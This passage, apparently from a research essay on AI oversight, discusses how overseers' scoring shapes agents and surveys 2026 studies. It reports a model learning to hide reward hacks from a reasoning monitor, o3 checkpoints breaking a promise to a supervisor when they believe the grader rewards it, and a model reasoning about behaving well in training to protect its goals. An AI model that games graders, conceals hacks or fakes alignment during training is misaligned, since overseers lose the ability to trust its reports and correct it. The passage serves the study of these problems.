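| Agent's reasoning | Overseer's reasoning | Overseer sees the money | Overseer sees only the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Causal | Two boxes | Two boxes |
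| Causal | Evidential | Two boxes | One box |
| Evidential | Causal | One box | Two boxes |
| Evidential | Evidential | One box | One box |

When the overseer sees how much money the agent's choice earned, she doesn't need to estimate it. The score she gives equals the payoff, so the agent faces the usual decision problem and its own decision theory determines what it chooses.

An evidential overseer who sees only the agent's choice scores one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $101,000, the average payoffs that go with each choice. The agent's choice causes the score, so causal and evidential agents both one-box. A causal overseer always scores two-boxing $1,000 higher than one-boxing, so both kinds of agent two-box.

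A causal overseer agrees that an agent which took one box probably has about $900,000, but if she reports this as its score, she rewards a choice she considers irrational. To get the behaviour she wants, she has to give the agent a score that she knows is a poor estimate of its winnings.

The result covers single decisions by agents that already have a model of the world. Oesterheld leaves open which theory describes existing learning algorithms.

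### Selection without foresight

A policy can adapt to an overseer's reaction even if nothing in the system represents that reaction. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment on digital organisms. The experimenters wanted to prevent fast replication, so they checked replication rates in certain episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate quickly in every episode except those.

Google had a similar result with a language model. During training, it accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Reward hacks are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. Terms related to hacking became 61% rarer in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the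 model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (Google, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*).

If those signs track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, with silent hacks rising from about 11 to 46 and openly discussed ones falling only from about 89 to 80. Much of the 61% fall would then reflect briefer or vaguer mentions rather than fewer open hacks.

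In a comparable run where Google hid the reasoning from the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the other run. It doesn't establish whether hacking itself would have increased without the penalty.

This could happen without the model knowing about the penalty. If a hack scores better when the reasoning doesn't mention it, gradient training makes unmentioned hacks more common, whatever produced the first ones. So the result is evidence of selection by training, but it doesn't show that the model reasoned about its graders.

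An overseer who reads the reasoning still has to allow for the change, because reasoning that mentions no hack becomes weaker evidence of honest work. Suppose the model hacks on 20% of tasks at the start and therefore on 25.2% at the end. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it has hacked when its reasoning mentions no hack rises from under 3% to about 11%.

Selection can also favour ways of thinking. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) discusses cognitive patterns, which are computations inside a model that influence its actions and can gain or lose influence during training. One such pattern might be working out what the grader wants and then doing it.

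Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) gives a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model. In that model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to dominate, and this relationship is close to a straight line on a log-log plot.

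An example with invented numbers shows why variety in training environments could matter. Suppose each environment has a special habit that scores as well there as reward-seeking but is useless elsewhere. Each habit starts with a weight of 1 in 100, and reward-seeking starts with a weight of 1 in a million. If a strategy succeeds in every environment, the whole training budget multiplies its weight by a million.

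- With one environment, the habit and reward-seeking both grow by a factor of a million, so the habit stays 10,000 times as common.
- With three environments, each habit grows only a hundredfold, and reward-seeking catches up.
- With six, each habit grows tenfold, and reward-seeking ends up ten times as common as any of them.

None of this requires the model to foresee how training will change it. But the winning strategy involves making predictions about the grader, so selection alone could produce a model that reasons about reactions.

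### Models that reason about the reaction

A model that tries to please its grader is hard to distinguish from one that does what its developers want, because both behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separate the two by changing what a model believes. They train two copies of it on thousands of invented documents. The documents for one copy say that the grader prefers one thing and the developers another, and the documents for the other copy swap these preferences. If the copies' behavior differs in the direction of the grader's supposed preference, the model is reward-seeking by the paper's definition.

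They needed the grader's and user's preferences to conflict because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too. They avoided stating the preferences in the prompt because a model may recognise the test. In one of their transcripts, gpt-5.5 treats a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and writes its code in the user's preferred style.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that they had trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right target, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four evaluations. The original model already favoured the grader, so the training may have been too weak to reverse this.

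They then studied four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In the most striking test, a model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then finds that it can't complete its coding task without the tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, with about 300 attempts in each case.

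| Checkpoint | Believes grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Believes grader rewards honesty and leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint sided with the grader in both cases. Its 87% rate was close to the rate before it read any of the documents, so the beliefs in the last column changed its behaviour most. Whether such a model is honest depends on whether it thinks the grader rewards honesty.

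The same trend appeared with neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the influence of the grader's preference grew during training, while results for conflicts between users, leadership and EU law changed little. This counts against the explanation that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents. The growth wasn't uniform, and the evidence was mixed on two of the four main evaluations. In a separate test, training gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

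Unlike the Google result, these experiments show that beliefs about the grader cause the behaviour. Some of the written reasoning makes the link explicit. One late checkpoint considered honesty, wrote "Would grader mark that as a pass?" and then broke its promise. Højmark and colleagues chose such transcripts as examples, but the early and late checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts on evaluations designed to bring out reward-seeking. Selection could still explain why the tendency grew during training.

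The o3 checkpoints were predicting how a grader would score an output, but a model can also consider how training will change it. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that the model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, that a misaligned action might be reinforced and so make similar actions more likely later. They found these examples while reviewing ordinary evaluations, in tasks that didn't mention training or future models.

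This is direct evidence of reasoning about a trainer's reaction, though it comes from selected examples and doesn't measure how much the reasoning affects the model's behaviour. In these cases the model seemed to be protecting goals that its developers would approve of, but the same reasoning could protect other goals. Suppose a model gains 1 each time it misbehaves, and training will remove the tendency if the model ever shows it there. If the model expects 10,000 uses after training, and cares about them, it does better to behave well until training ends. Its developers would see the same good behaviour in training whichever goals it was protecting.
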